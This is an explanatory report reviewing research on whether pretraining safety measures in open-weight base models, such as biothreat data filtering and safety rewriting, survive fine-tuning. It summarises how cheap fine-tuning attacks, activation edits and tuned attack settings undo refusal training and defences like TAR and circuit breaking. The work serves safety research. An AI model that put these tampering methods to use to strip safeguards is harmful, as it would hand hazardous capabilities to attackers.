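# Does safety built into pretraining survive fine-tuning of open base models?

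## Base models and the ways to build safety into pretraining

A base model is a language model at the end of pretraining, the long first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text. It has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Some developers publish the weights of their base models, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further. Any protection built into such a model has to come from pretraining. Researchers have tried leaving hazardous text out of the training data, adding text that teaches safe conduct, and labelling text for its quality or safety. This report is about how much of the effect remains after someone else fine-tunes the model, meaning trains it further on a much smaller set of data.

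### How a language model is made

Pretraining uses a huge body of text, much of it from the web, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, arithmetic, how people write on forums and a fair amount of virology, because all of these help it predict the next token.

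The later stages are easy to follow in *Olmo 3*, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) along with the finished models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and another 50 or 100 billion tokens trained the model to handle longer documents. The result is a base model. Post-training then consists of supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. For the version with 32 billion parameters (another word for weights), the base stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs and post-training took about nine.

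Midtraining slightly blurs the distinction between base models and assistants. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the word has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, typically with more specialised data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call the same stage annealing. Ettinger's team counts it as part of base training, and included instruction data and worked reasoning in it to prepare the model for posttraining. So a recent base model may already have trained on many requests and helpful answers.

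### What a base model does with a request

A base model continues text in a likely way. When asked how to get red wine out of a carpet, it may answer, list more household questions, or produce a forum reply telling the questioner to use the search function. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes next-word prediction as "only a proxy for what we want these models to do". Post-training narrows the gap between what the model does and what developers want, producing an instruction-tuned model that answers when it should and, if the developer included safety training, refuses when it should.

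In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful output 68.6% of the time, and its chat version never did. For Gemma-7B, the rate was 85.4% for the base version and 2.1% for the fine-tuned one. An attacker who starts from a base checkpoint doesn't need to remove refusal training, because the model hasn't had any.

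Base models still refuse some harmful requests. *base llms refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested three base models on 100 harmful instructions and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Commenters suspected the training data, because Alibaba had put instruction data into Qwen2's pretraining and Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. That can't fully explain the refusals, since LLaMA 1, whose data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half the time, often by saying it didn't understand. The simplest explanation is that the test prompts present the model as an assistant, and assistants in ordinary text sometimes refuse requests.

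These refusals offer little protection because they depend on the prompt, and whoever runs the model writes the prompt. In the same discussion, an older base model called Pythia refused 13% of the requests under a bare prompt and all of them after an introduction describing a helpful, polite assistant. In the post's experiments, deleting a single direction from the models' internal activations also nearly eliminated refusals in two of the three base models.

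### What fine-tuning changes, and who can do it

Fine-tuning uses the same machinery as pretraining on far less data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

− Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the weights at the start, sᵢ for the standing instructions in example i, uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the answer the trainer wants. In words: change the weights until the wanted answers become probable. No term in the expression protects anything the model did before. An earlier habit survives only if the change happens to leave it alone.

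Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) explains that LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 correction to it uses two matrices of 4,096 × 16 numbers each, about 131,000 in total, or 0.8% as many. Vishnubhotla's group ran all of its experiments, on models of up to eight billion parameters, on one rented GPU.

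A company that keeps its weights private can restrict what customers use the model for, monitor them, limit their rate of use and cut them off. The InstructGPT paper lists these controls and warns that harmful uses become hard to limit once a model is open. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that this is because access rules have no effect when everyone has access, and users can run the model without input and output filters. The developer also gets no notice when someone fine-tunes the model on their own hardware. Once the weights are published, the developer can do little more than take down the download page. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, says that after publication "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

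### Three changes to the pretraining data

Data filtering removes documents before pretraining begins. For example, a developer might remove a virology paper on what helps a virus spread between mammals, so that the model never trains on it. O'Brien and colleagues filter with a keyword list, and in some versions a small classifier then judges the documents the list has caught. They add that several leading developers have mentioned doing their own filtering, but none has said precisely what it removed or how well it worked.

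The second measure adds or rewrites text. For example, a web page that explains how to read a partner's messages and cut her off from her friends could be rewritten to describe the same behaviour as abuse, explain the harm and tell the reader where a victim can find help. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to produce 100 billion tokens of such rewritten text. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and gives its reasons, and then turned those dialogues into moral lessons written like ordinary educational pages. They object to simply deleting harmful pages because this also removes history. In one of their examples, a web page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation between a parent and a child about racism.

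Conditional pretraining labels text without changing or removing it. A comment thread full of racial abuse, for example, stays in the data with a label that means "harmful", so the model learns how labelled text differs from the rest. Whoever runs the model can then steer it away from the label. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe passages. When their model generates text, a search procedure discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that marker. This procedure is software that runs around the model, and a person who wants harmful output from an open-weight model will not switch it on. The benefit for a public release therefore depends on how the labels changed the weights.

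### Not knowing and not helping

People often call a model "safe" without saying whether it lacks hazardous knowledge or has a disposition not to share it. A model that lacks the knowledge has no useful instructions to give a would-be poisoner, while a model with the disposition has them but tends to decline. Some papers call this disposition a propensity.

Safety from missing knowledge should fail differently under fine-tuning than safety from a learned disposition. To restore missing knowledge, an attacker has to find text that contains it and train the model on that text. Reversing a disposition takes only some examples of compliance, since the facts are already in the weights. Neither kind of safety produces the other. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information given in the prompt, because the models lacked the facts but had not been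 made reluctant to use them. The rewriting by Maini's group, by contrast, aims to preserve factual content.

The distinction also makes sense of two results that otherwise look contradictory. Filtering worked well for O'Brien's team on biology, but Maini and colleagues found that a model trained on only the safest-rated text was slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests than one trained on unfiltered text (43.8% against 38.8%). O'Brien's team speculates that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, while toxicity or a tendency to comply needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost anything. This explanation fits both results, and it implies that success at keeping knowledge out of a model is weak evidence about its dispositions.

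### Safe at release, and safe afterwards

A base model can be safe at release and lose that safety within an hour of further training. Many studies measure safety only at release. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), for instance, base models pretrained with regular safety reflections complied with as few as 1.01% of harmful prompts, compared with 9.89% for a model pretrained without them. That is a good result for a base model as published, but the test came before any fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the safety survives it.

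Maini and colleagues tested an ordinary model and a safety-pretrained model at three points. Straight after pretraining, the ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model 11%. After instruction tuning that included refusal examples, both rates fell to nearly zero, so a test at this point alone would have shown no benefit from the safer pretraining. When both models were then fine-tuned on school mathematics, the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, while the safety-pretrained model's rose only slightly.

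This is encouraging, but the models had already received safety training on top of pretraining before the mathematics training. That matters a lot for base models, because anyone who downloads one can skip the safety training, and someone with bad intentions certainly will.

### Why researchers turned to pretraining

Interest in building safety into pretraining grew out of disappointment with adding it afterward. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on small or innocent-looking datasets. They counted how many of 330 harmful instructions led to responses that an automated judge gave the worst possible score. The rates before fine-tuning vary because the system prompts did.

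| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none openly harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

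Training on the ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service cost less than $0.20. The last two rows also worried people because Alpaca and Dolly are everyday data, and a developer who used them would not have intended to weaken safety.

The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions token by token and found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. Forcing the base models to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut harmful output to 2.1% for Llama-2 and 1.0% for Gemma, close to the rates for the safety-trained versions. The safety training of that period was also easy to remove. Six steps of harmful fine-tuning raised the Llama-2 chat model's rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9%.

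Later work supports the finding about everyday data, but the results are less uniform. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found more harmful output in every combination of model and ordinary data. The scores were noisy, and changing only the random seed could move a harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82. When they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, most of the damage disappeared, which suggests that the new content was the cause. Vishnubhotla and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and found that safety generally dipped in the first one or two passes through the data and recovered later. Both of their eight-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began, and one smaller model ended up safer. Some of the apparent harm was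 spurious, because models trained on multiple-choice questions answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of those letters unsafe. Harmless fine-tuning therefore reduces safety less reliably than it seemed to in 2023. Neither study tested deliberately harmful data, so the earlier results for such data still hold.

Both groups call their starting points "base" models, but these had already been through instruction tuning, so none of this work fine-tuned a base model in the strict sense. It showed that fine-tuning easily undoes safety training added after pretraining, and the hope that safety built into pretraining would hold up better is an inference from that. Qi and colleagues had already raised the possibility in 2023, when they listed stricter selection of pretraining data among the possible remedies. They expected it to reduce the scope and severity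 of harmful behaviour but not to prevent it completely, since a model can generalise beyond its training text.

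## How persistence under fine-tuning is measured

The cleanest way to test whether a pretraining safety measure survives fine-tuning is to train two models that differ only in that measure, fine-tune both in the same way, and test them before and after. The gap between the two models' scores before fine-tuning shows the measure's effect at release, and the gap afterward shows how much of that effect remains.

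### Matched models

To keep other factors equal, O'Brien and colleagues gave all of their models the same architecture and the same number of training tokens, 550 billion. Filtering had shrunk some of the datasets, so the filtered models trained on part of their data twice to reach that total. For one version, the team also replaced the documents it removed from midtraining with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Without these replacements, the filtered model might have done badly on questions about dangerous biology simply because it had trained on less science.

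Comparing models from different developers is much cheaper but much less informative. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) ranked eleven open models by how well they held up under fine-tuning. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first, and they suggest that its high-quality synthetic training data might be the reason. They may be right, but Phi-3-Mini differs from the other models in many other ways, and a ranking can't show which differences explain the result.

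Matched models are rare because producing them means paying for pretraining several times. O'Brien's team pretrained its models under a computing contract worth $476,000. The other open studies of safety filtering that the team lists used models with fewer than two billion parameters.

The team ran adversarial fine-tuning on biology papers and benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, with identical settings. The benign run is a useful check because Wikipedia articles can't teach a model much about enhancing viruses. If hazardous knowledge returns after training on them, it was probably in the weights before fine-tuning.

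### Two kinds of score

Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the questions test closely related expert knowledge instead of asking for hazardous facts directly, on the assumption that a model without the related knowledge will also lack the hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 70% of the biology questions right.

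The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Researchers give the model a fixed list of requests, and a second model, the judge, decides whether each answer complied. Some judges grade the answers instead. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used one called StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is.

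WMDP accuracy suits data filtering, which targets what a model knows, and attack success rate (ASR) suits methods that target how it is disposed to behave. ASR is harder to interpret for a base model, which may fail to help only because it fails to follow the request. Before any tampering, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 0.31 on StrongREJECT and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.64. Hossain's group thinks the base model's poor instruction-following explains most of the difference. Teaching a model to follow instructions could therefore raise a low score even if the model had no safety to lose.

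Either score needs to be paired with a measure of general ability. When Hossain's group tuned an attack on Qwen3-8B solely to maximize harmfulness, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. A model that complies with every request but gets most answers wrong is of little use to a criminal. For its main results, the group therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth.

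### The change in attack success rate

The simplest measure of persistence is the change in ASR:

ΔASR = ASR after fine-tuning − ASR before fine-tuning

Suppose a hypothetical Model A complies with 2% of harmful requests at release and 40% after fine-tuning, so its ΔASR is 38 percentage points. A hypothetical Model B goes from 10% to 15%, so its ΔASR is 5 points. Someone who tested the models only at release would choose A, but B's safety persisted and B is safer after fine-tuning.

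The final score and the change in score can also rank models differently. Suppose fine-tuning raises model C's compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 30% and model D's from 50% to 55%. D rose by only 5 points and C by 25, but D still complies more often. D's rise was small partly because it had less safety to lose, just as a model that starts at 95% can't rise by more than 5 points. The final score matters more to someone deciding whether to publish a model, while ΔASR is the better guide to whether a training method's effect lasts, provided the starting scores are reported with it.

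If the models are matched, comparing their changes also shows how much of the benefit has been lost. Suppose an ordinary model goes from 40% to 60% and its safety-pretrained twin goes from 10% to 50%. The twin's change is 20 points larger, so its advantage shrinks by 20 points, from 30 to 10.

Detecting a small change reliably requires many test requests. If B's scores came from 100 requests each, the standard error of its 5-point rise would be roughly 4.7 points, so the rise could easily be chance.

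Two scores also don't show what happens between them. Dahlgren and Muhamed point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish with the same score. They test each model every 100 steps and multiply its error rate on WMDP biology questions by its average accuracy on three general tests. The model's score is the area under the curve of this product over the course of fine-tuning. The method is sensible, but they used only 100 questions per test, so small differences in their ranking mean little.

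### The attack budget

Safety that survives ten steps of fine-tuning may not survive a thousand, so every result depends on how much training the attacker gets. Unique examples are the different texts in the fine-tuning data. A step is one update of the weights, and the batch size is the number of texts used in each update. Multiplying steps by batch size gives the number of texts processed, counting repeats, and multiplying that by the average text length in tokens gives the total number of tokens. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. A rate that is too low barely changes the model, and one that is too high can wreck it.

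O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained on 80,000 examples twice in batches of 16, for a total of 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They compared this with ten earlier papers that had used fine-tuning to draw biological knowledge out of models with at least a billion parameters. The shortest of the earlier tests, by Hu and colleagues (2024), ran for 8 steps, and the longest, by Łucki and colleagues (2024), ran for 3,000. The ten papers include *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, in which Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) set out to check other teams' claims. The last column below multiplies the largest batch by the largest number of steps, which gives an upper limit because the two may come from different experiments.

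| Test | Most unique examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Texts processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

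Step counts alone can exaggerate the difference in size between two tests, or even reverse it, because the number of texts per step varies. O'Brien's team ran ten times as many steps as the durability study by Qi's group but processed only about two and a half times as many texts. Łucki's test ran for 3,000 steps but used one text per step, so it was far smaller than Tamirisa's 500-step test. The figures also cover the full length of each test, and an attack can succeed long before the end, so they don't show how many steps each defence survived.

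### The record of tamper-resistant post-training

Before turning to pretraining, researchers tried to make finished models resist fine-tuning. Other groups have tested one of these methods, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), again and again. Tamirisa and colleagues start by scrambling the model's internal representations of hazardous text. Then they rehearse attacks. In each of 750 rounds, the program simulates fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps, measures how much protection is left, and adjusts the original weights so that such attacks achieve less. Formally, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

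λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

The first term averages over the simulated attacks, and it is low when the attacked model remains very uncertain about the next token of hazardous text. The second term keeps the model close to the original model on ordinary text. The two λs set the weight of each term.

TAR's first results looked very good. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly without a defence and 28.1% with TAR. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model still averaged only 35.2%, while models with other defences rose back above 60%. However, TAR also lowered the model's score on general knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7%. It did much less for refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

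Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original biology attacks on a published TAR model. Tamirisa's group had reported that two of the three failed completely. When each attack was run with five random seeds, the best run of every attack brought accuracy back above 60%. Switching to standard training software or slightly changing the learning-rate schedule made the attacks more reliable. Fine-tuning on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also restored much of the knowledge, so TAR had hidden that knowledge without removing it.

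The group's explanation is that TAR makes the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, so the attacker's model breaks before it can learn anything. Tamirisa's team had rejected an earlier version of TAR's objective because it disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, and the final version seems to have kept some of that weakness.

Tamirisa's team also reported its results in a way that made TAR look stronger. Qi and colleagues quote a version of the paper that claims resistance to 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, and both largely succeeded, as the original paper reported. Averaging can hide such successes. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two brought it back to 65%, the average would be under 28%, which looks like an excellent defence even though an attacker needs only one of the two successful attacks.

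RepNoise, a related method that pushes the model's representations of harmful answers towards random noise, did no better. At two of the three learning rates its developers had tested, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid much of the protection.

Che and colleagues tested eight methods of unlearning, meaning the removal of knowledge from a finished model. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 70% to between 24% and 32%. The best tampering attack on each model then raised it to at least 57% for seven of the eight methods, and 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the leading methods. TAR was the exception at 36%, but the TAR model could barely write fluently, scoring 0.12 on a conversation test where the original model scored 0.78. Its low accuracy is therefore weak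 evidence that it resists tampering.

As of 2026, these defences still failed against tampering. Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of tampering attack on 21 open models of up to eight billion parameters, five of which had published defences. They tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model. For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while leaving general ability largely intact. They then applied seven defences to three models themselves, including the base version of Llama-3-8B. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

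Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. One called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help against accidents or an attacker who makes little effort, but it doesn't protect against someone who keeps trying.

*TamperBench* also compares base models with their post-trained versions. After malicious tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base version. Among the Llama 3 models, however, the instruction-tuned versions were usually slightly more harmful than the base versions. Refusal training therefore gives no consistent protection once an attacker has the weights. *TamperBench* covers only defences that rely on refusal and leaves models that lack harmful knowledge to future work, so its results are not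 evidence against data filtering.

### What a passed test leaves open

Qi and colleagues compare these tests to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. Similarly, a model that passes a fine-tuning test has resisted only the attacks its testers tried. However many attacks fail, a later one could still succeed and refute the claim that the model is resistant.

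Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that TAR and another defence, SEAM, are also vulnerable to simple attacks that require no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* extends this kind of testing to a safety-pretrained model, arguing that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights.

A badly tuned attack makes a defence look strong. O'Brien's adversarial test was very long but fairly narrow. Two of its four runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA, all with the same learning rate and batch size. Given how a change of schedule affected TAR, searching over many settings, like the 40 that Hossain's group tried, would be a valuable addition even if every run were shorter.

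Chance also affects safety scores. Fraser and colleagues, who had found large differences between random seeds, also got different scores when they tested the same fine-tuned model several times. The scores varied more than the original model's did. Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Raising it made their Llama models more harmful on average and had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. Fine-tuning one model and testing it once is therefore not enough to distinguish a small effect from noise.

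The judge adds its own errors. The one that Fraser's group used agreed well with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But a judge can still make the same mistake repeatedly, as one did with the single-letter answers in the study by Vishnubhotla's group. Changing the prompt can matter just as much. An early TAR model scored near 25% on the WMDP biology questions in the standard format, but above 45% when Qi's group put the same questions in a chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers.

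A model can also do well on multiple-choice questions without the knowledge they are meant to test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. They then gave three other models the answer options without the questions, and these models scored between 50% and 55%. On 405 of the 1,273 questions, all three chose the right answer. Dropping those questions lowered the unfiltered model's accuracy from 52.8% to 43.2%, so a good part of its apparent knowledge had been guesswork. The team also wrote a version of the test in which the model sees each answer separately, and they compare the probabilities it assigns to them.

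A filtered model's low score can also mislead, because the model might have had less practice with multiple-choice biology questions. To check, O'Brien's team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples that contained none of the hazardous material. Both models improved by about two points on the harder questions, so the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points.

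## Removing biological-threat text from pretraining

The largest public test of whether the effects of data filtering survive fine-tuning appears to be a study by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They released it in August 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They wanted to produce a model with little knowledge of biological threats, even after someone trains it on the subject.

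WMDP's biology questions served as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They cover virology, reverse genetics, viral vectors and the history of bioweapons, and a working virologist would know much of the material. "Threat-related" below means text on these subjects.

### How the filter works

WMDP comes with 24,453 threat-related biology papers and 66,360 papers on general biology. The team gave 15,231 of the threat-related papers to Llama 3.3 70B and had it list scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, then had it remove those unrelated to biological risk. The team kept only terms with at least 40% of their appearances in threat-related papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

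A program then searched every pretraining document for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two. This search takes very little compute, and it cleared 91.58% of the roughly 410 million documents. Depending on the version, the filter either removed the remaining documents immediately or sent them to a classifier.

The classifier is a fine-tuned copy of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model better suited to labelling text than writing it. Hazardous facts can also appear in news stories or lecture notes, so the team needed more than scientific papers to train it. They had another model rewrite papers as articles, lecture transcripts and exams, and added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier splits long documents into chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is threat-related. The team set the cut-off at 0.0105, so one chunk with a probability just above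 1% was enough to remove the whole document.

The "strong" filter uses only the blocklist. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The "weak" filter is identical during pretraining but adds the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. Even the most compute-intensive version, which uses the classifier at both stages, added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model. About half of that was used to generate the classifier's training examples.

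In the team's tests, the blocklist caught 98% of threat-related documents. The tests left out web pages that explain something dangerous in everyday words, with none of the listed terms, because the only web pages included were ones the blocklist had already caught. The other test documents were scientific papers and rewritten papers. The team didn't measure the filter's accuracy on the actual pretraining data, since labelling enough of it would have been very hard.

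The blocklist removes a lot of harmless text. It includes terms such as "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "inactivated vaccine". Llama labelled about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had caught and marked only about 11% as threat-related, even though it was told to flag borderline cases. If those pages were typical, nearly nine in ten of the web pages that the strong filter removed were harmless. Another version of the filter, with the classifier's cut-off at 0.5, removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth as many as the blocklist alone, which also suggests that the blocklist catches much harmless text.

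The classifier also made odd mistakes, at least with the very low cut-off. It removed a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about how to stop people reverse-engineering software.

### Scores before any attack

The models have 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as Pythia, the older base model. They trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, about half of it web text, 30% academic text and 20% instructions and answers. The team included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would learn some threat-related knowledge that filtering could prevent. The models had no instruction tuning afterward, so they are strictly base models.

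The table below gives scores on the team's two stricter versions of the WMDP biology test. The first has 868 multiple-choice questions, with the easily guessed ones removed. The second has 1,076 questions and scores each answer separately, so it leaves out 197 questions that make no sense that way, such as one with "Both A and C" as an option. Guessing gives 25% on either version. The last column averages four tests of general ability: MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, and three tests of common sense and reading.

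| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Multiple choice | Separate answers | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist ("strong") | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier ("weak") | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
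| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the multiple-choice scores for the first three models are 43.2%, 34.7% and 33.9%. The discrepancy is too small to matter.

O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models' scores as close to random chance. That is true of the separate-answer questions, where every filtered model scored within two points of 25%, but on the multiple-choice questions, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. A score of 34% on 868 questions is too high to be luck, so the filtered models either retain some of the biology or use clues in the answer options. The separate-answer results make the second explanation more likely but don't prove it.

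Filtering seems to reduce general ability only slightly. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. With the weak filter, the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. Removing virology papers is unlikely to cause such a large gain, so it probably reflects variation between training runs. The team trained only one model for each filter, so a difference of a point or two means little. The team's claim of no overall damage also covers only abilities outside biology.

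### Circuit breaking

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. They considered circuit breaking the most tamper-resistant existing method and left out TAR, which takes a lot of compute to train and had done badly in other groups' tests.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations, and later layers work from them. Circuit breaking trains LoRA corrections at several layers with two goals. On harmless text, the activations should stay as they were. On hazardous text, they should end up at right angles to the old ones, which means that

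h_new · h_old = 0

where h_old is the original list of activations and h_new the corrected one. Later layers that relied on information along the old direction no longer find any there, so the model's output on the subject breaks down. The team also tested a variant with latent adversarial training. In this variant, a second procedure disturbs the activations during training to bring the hazardous answers back out, and the corrections have to hold up against it.

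Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering did about equally well. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did on the separate-answer ones. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt contained 16 worked examples, but filtering did better on average when the prompt began with a string that a search procedure had optimized to draw out correct answers.

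The main difference between the two methods is that circuit breaking leaves the biology the model has already learned in the weights and adds corrections that disrupt its use. An attacker only has to undo those corrections, whereas an attacker with a filtered model has to teach it the missing material.

### What fine-tuning brought back

For the adversarial test, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on WMDP's threat-related papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because the training papers included those that experts had used to write the WMDP questions on which the models were tested.

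Every model's score rose, but the filtered models still finished noticeably below the unfiltered one, as O'Brien and colleagues report in a plain-language account of the study. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little training. The team calls a model tamper-resistant if its score stays below the unfiltered model's after tampering, which is a modest standard. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but they hope it will resist enough to stop people who have trouble getting such data.

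The benign run, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText, gave the clearest result. The filtered models' scores on threat-related questions didn't improve, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The circuit-broken model evidently still had the biological knowledge in its weights, whereas the filtered models had probably never learned most of it.

A third kind of attack directly altered the models' activations while they processed a prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. It worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions but not on separate-answer questions. The team suspects that the attack made the models better at answering multiple-choice questions without teaching them any biology, which would fit other signs that the multiple-choice format overstates what a model knows. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted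 this attack better than filtering did on multiple-choice questions, but worse on separate-answer questions.

The conference version of the paper adds an attack that uses the removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on 150 million tokens from the 80,000 midtraining documents that the classifier scored highest. This raised scores less than the same amount of text from the WMDP papers did, especially on separate-answer questions. Text that is only on the right subject therefore seems to be a poor substitute for papers that experts selected. The team expects the gap to narrow if an attacker has everything the filter removed, and it has not released those documents.

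### A challenge to the fine-tuning results

The team published its models and invited others to attack them. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) did so in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and concluded that much of the apparent resistance comes from how the weights happen to be arranged.

Two models with different weights can give exactly the same outputs. Because fine-tuning starts from the weights, it can still be fast for one model and slow for the other, and testing their outputs at release can't reveal this difference.

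Rosati and colleagues also prove that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning. Their simplest example has an input X that is either −1 or +1, and a correct answer Y that always equals X. The model has a single weight, a, and its output is aX. At release a = 0, so the output is always 0 and says nothing about Y. The error is

½(a − 1)²

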